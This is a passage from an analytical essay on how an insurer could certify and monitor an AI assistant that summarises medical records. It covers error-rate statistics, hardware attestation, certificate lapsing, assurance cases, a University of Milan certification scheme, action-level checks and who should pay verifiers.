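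The calculation also assumes that doctors notice every serious error. In a preliminary study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians working without help found only 50.4% of the important omissions, spending about 11 minutes on each review. If the insurer's doctors missed half of the serious errors, a clean test would support a limit of only 0.2%. With the software's marks, the clinicians and the software together caught 79.0% of the omissions, which would bring the limit down to about 0.13%. The study used an AI model to determine what counted as an omission, and doctors looking only for serious errors might do better. The insurer could measure how many errors its doctors catch by planting errors among the 3,000 summaries.

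The software's own guarantee is available now, but its target is much looser. Certifying the 15% limit on unmarked omissions takes at least 19 checked documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05. By the same calculation, a limit of 0.1% would take at least 2,995. In the longest hospital records, which averaged about 360 sentences, the software marked 66% of the sentences as possible omissions, so a claims handler who checked every mark would read most of the record. The AI models that do the marking cost 87 cents a record, or $870,000 for a million records.

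### Linking the test to the system in use

A vendor that runs an open model on its own servers could list the digests of the weights, instructions and surrounding software in the test report, then use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to show that it is running the same ones. Property-based attestation would let an auditing program sign the test result together with the digests. Schnabl and colleagues estimate a fivefold cost for GPUs with TEE protection.

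A vendor that rents its model would need the developer to promise, at a minimum, to serve one named version until a stated date and to announce any change to the software that serves it. That promise would be a first-party statement, so the insurer should give it less weight than a hardware report.

### Why the certificate has to lapse when the system changes

At one million summaries a year, an error rate of 0.1% means 1,000 expected serious errors. If we assume each costs the insurer $2,000, the expected loss is $2 million a year. If an update raises the error rate to 1%, the expected number of serious errors rises to 10,000 and the expected loss to $20 million.

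Monitoring would probably catch such an update, but not quickly. Suppose doctors check 300 random summaries each month and raise an alarm if they find at least two serious errors. At an error rate of 1%, they would have an 80% chance of raising the alarm in any month. At 0.1%, they would have a 3.7% chance of a false alarm. But in one month at 1%, the assistant would make about 830 serious errors, costing $1.7 million, which is most of the loss the insurer had accepted for the whole year.

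The certificate therefore has to lapse as soon as the system changes, before anyone knows whether the change did any harm. New weights, new instructions, new software for selecting pages or a failed hardware report should each void it. It should also have a fixed expiry date.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes mandatory liability insurance with less strict requirements for reassessment. An insurer would reassess a developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, and cover ordinary updates under the existing policy. That makes sense for a policy on a whole company, but an ordinary update can be dangerous for summaries, as when Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its answers short.

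Under strict lapsing, a system that changed every month would need full retests costing $1.8 million a year, nearly as much as the losses they are meant to limit. The vendor could reduce this cost by making fewer changes and by keeping the old version running while doctors test the new one. If they checked 300 summaries, at a cost of $15,000, and found no errors, that would support a 1% limit on the error rate, and the insurer might then let the new version handle a tenth of the records. Even at a 1% error rate, the new version would then cause losses at a rate of $2 million a year, instead of the $20 million if it handled every record.

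Monitoring would be cheaper with AI judges, but the judges also need regular checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) notes that hospitals document care differently and that clinical standards change with new guidelines and treatments. A judge that worked well in January could be wrong about a new drug in June, even if nobody had changed the judge or the assistant.

### Paying for errors and correcting them

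The expected loss is $2 a summary at an error rate of 0.1% and $20 at 1%. A vendor that charges $5 a summary could cover the $2 loss itself, but would need insurance or a cap on its payouts to survive an update that raised the error rate to 1%.

To correct the errors as well, the insurer would have to find them. After a bad month, it would have about 83,000 suspect summaries, and having doctors check them all would cost $4.2 million, more than twice the expected loss. The vendor could instead run the previous version on the same records and have doctors read only the summaries whose diagnoses, allergies or treatments differ. The vendor would have to keep the records, the summaries and the previous version to do this. The insurer should also promise to reopen the affected claims.

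### Assurance cases

Someone must still explain why all seven elements together support the certificate. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that makers of critical systems in healthcare, nuclear power and the car industry use such arguments to show regulators that they meet certification standards.

In the version that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, recommend, the authors of a case also record "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. A case for the 0.1% claim might include the following:

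| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The guide covers the errors that matter | Two doctors agreed on most of 500 summaries | Nobody asked claimants what they considered serious |
| The test records resemble future ones | The insurer drew them at random from last quarter | A new hospital has joined |
| The doctors found the errors | They caught most of the planted ones | Real errors may be harder to spot |
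| The tested system is the one in use | Signed hardware reports | The developer rents out the model and can change it |

If a reviewer were 95% confident in each of these four claims, and the doubts were independent, they could be only 81% confident that all four were true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that confidence is hard to quantify, although trying to do so can improve the safety case. People still do most of the reviewing by hand.

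Assurance cases can also show where a vendor depends on its suppliers. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular cases in which a manufacturer relies on properties its suppliers guarantee. If no supplier can guarantee an assumption, the assumption restricts how customers may use the product. For example, if the model's developer won't promise to keep the model unchanged, the vendor could limit the assistant to claims that a person will check anyway.

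### Can anyone assure a learned component?

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a case for the model itself could ever be strong. In what they call the dependability perspective, the people who build and assess a critical system must understand almost completely how it works and what could go wrong. Nobody has that understanding of a large neural network, and tests can cover only a small fraction of its possible inputs. They conclude that nobody can give strong assurance that a learned component is accurate, so engineers should treat it as untrusted and put checks around it.

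This argument is convincing against certifying that the model interprets records correctly. It is weaker against the 0.1% claim, which covers one unchanging system, a limited set of records and a modest error rate. An insurer can tolerate 1,000 errors a year if it has priced them in, but the designer of an aircraft's controls can't. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a spectrum of positions between their own and the view that developers can make the AI itself trustworthy. They also think a model summarising supplied text has little opportunity to insert unrelated material, though it may still misinterpret the text.

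Their recommendation to add outside checks is useful either way. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that policy should focus on the deployed system and its use, not only on the model. They expect that checking a system built around a language model will often require more AI, and they want the checker to be different from the system it monitors and demonstrably more reliable. For the assistant, ordinary software could compare the summary with the coded allergy list, and a different model could look for unsupported diagnoses. The insurer should test the assistant and its checks together, because the error rate after the checks is the one that matters to it.

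### The University of Milan's certification scheme

In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, led by the University of Milan, propose a certification procedure. Such an application can behave well in several ways, so a certifier can't write down one correct output. Instead, a certification authority describes a set of behaviours that are compatible with the desired property. An accredited laboratory collects the evidence, and the authority signs a certificate if the evidence supports at least one of those behaviours.

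The authority sets out the checks in a hypergraph, a diagram whose links can join several steps at once. The result of one check can determine the next. For example, an application might have to write a configuration file that keeps a service running when one machine fails. If the file creates several copies of the service, the laboratory checks how the file routes traffic among them. If it uses a load balancer that adds and removes copies, the laboratory checks the minimum and maximum number of copies. The checks can cover the model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its responses and the finished product. The certificate includes the plan and the evidence.

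The researchers tested the scheme on three modules of a 2026 application for assessing the security of cloud systems:

| Module | Property | Rule for passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends security checks | The order of the list doesn't affect the choice | Bias below a limit the authority chooses | Average bias from 0.52 to 0.76 for four models |
| Explains the results | Readability | For every result, at least one of five explanations is readable | Failed with all four prompts |
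| Writes deployment files | Security | At least one of ten files has the required settings | An older model passed with two of four prompts, a newer one with all four |

For the first module, they shuffled the list of available checks and compared the two sets of recommendations. If the module recommended ten checks each time and four appeared in both sets, the bias was 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. This measure also counts ordinary variation between runs as bias.

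The passing rules are the scheme's main weakness. With one prompt, the older model passed the security test although only 1 of its 10 files was secure. Under such a rule, an insurer could certify an assistant that got nine out of ten summaries wrong. The authority can also set no limit on order bias. In the paper's example, the resulting certificate records a bias of 0.64, so a customer who read only the name of the property would be badly misled. Authorities can set stricter rules, and the certificate shows which ones they used.

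If the developer keeps its training secret, the laboratory leaves that part out or relies on the developer's documents. The authority also has to define every compatible behaviour by hand, which Bena and colleagues call a significant burden. Bena and colleagues have not yet worked out the chain of trust, including each participant's role and the rules that govern a certificate over its lifetime. For medical summaries, an authority would still need a definition of a serious error before it could draw the diagram.

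### Certifying the action instead

The insurer might not need to certify the assistant if it could check each decision before acting on it. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (June 2026), Salfeld-Nebgen proposes such checks for AI agents, modelled on how institutions supervise doctors and judges. A doctor can think about a prescription in any way, but needs a valid licence and a verified patient record to issue it.

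Before taking a high-risk action, an agent declares it to a central service, which issues a random identifier and a list of required evidence. The agent collects a signed statement from each independent source, and each signature covers the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse old evidence. The service checks the signatures, applies fixed rules, and refuses the action unless every condition holds. In the prescribing example, the evidence comes from the patient's health record, a drug-interaction service and a check of the prescriber's licence.

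In insurance, the rule might be that nobody can reject a claim because of an illness unless the treating hospital confirms the diagnosis. The claimant whose mother has diabetes would then be safe even if the summary were wrong. The 0.1% certificate wouldn't protect this claimant in the same way, because it allows up to 1,000 such errors a year. If 50,000 of the million claims end in rejection and each confirmation costs $20, the checks would cost $1 million a year, and that cost wouldn't rise if an update made the summaries worse.

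The checks leave a lot unproved. A signature shows that the hospital confirmed the diagnosis, but the hospital could be mistaken. Someone also has to decide which actions need checks and write correct rules for them. If the insurer checks rejections but not payments, a summary that omits an illness could still lead it to pay a claim it should have refused. Facts can also change between the check and the action, and an agent could reach a harmful goal through steps that each pass. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges these limits and warns that the cost may be too high for routine operations. An insurer could reasonably use the checks for rejections and rely on the statistical certificate for everything else.

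### Who should certify, and who should pay

Under the most developed proposals, governments would license private verifiers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the idea "regulatory markets", in which the state sets the outcomes it wants and AI developers pay licensed private regulators to oversee them. The nonprofit Fathom has turned a related proposal into model legislation.

The best argument for this approach is that specialists who compete for work can update their tests faster than a legislature can change the law. Shared standards would also save companies from building their own. For example, a verifier with an agreed test for medical summaries could serve many insurers. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* describes hospitals and other users of AI developing their own checks largely from scratch, with no standard way to vet an outside evaluator. In it, Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI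 officer at the Mount Sinai hospital system, says that auditing every use would be unworkable but that outside audits make sense for high-risk decisions.

The main objection is that vendors would choose and pay their verifiers. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. The temptation to be lenient grows if a certificate also protects the vendor from lawsuits, as a failed California bill backed by Fathom would have allowed. The state could revoke lenient verifiers' licences, but it would need enough expertise to recognise leniency.

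A government body could do the certifying itself. It wouldn't depend on vendors for income, and the law could give it access to records and models that a private auditor would have to negotiate for. The usual objection is that officials know less about AI than developers do and can't keep up with it. This is a serious problem for judging frontier models but less of one for medical summaries, because the test needs random records, a scoring guide and doctors, and these stay much the same when the model changes. The volume of work would be harder to manage, since every product and update would need a new test.

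The third option is to have the people who rely on the certificate pay for it. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers that needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. American car insurers still fund an institute that rates car safety. Ten insurers that used the same assistant on similar records could split a $150,000 test for $15,000 each, and none of them would gain from a flattering result. Each might prefer to let the other nine pay, but at that price they could probably agree to share it.

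A more serious objection is that these insurers would not bear all the harm. An omission that leads to an overpayment costs the insurer money, while an invented diagnosis that leads to a rejected claim may save it money. An auditor working for insurers could therefore look harder for omissions than for invented diagnoses. If these insurers had to compensate claimants they wrongly rejected because of a bad summary, as car insurers pay when their customers injure pedestrians, they would have a reason to pay for a test that counted both kinds of error.
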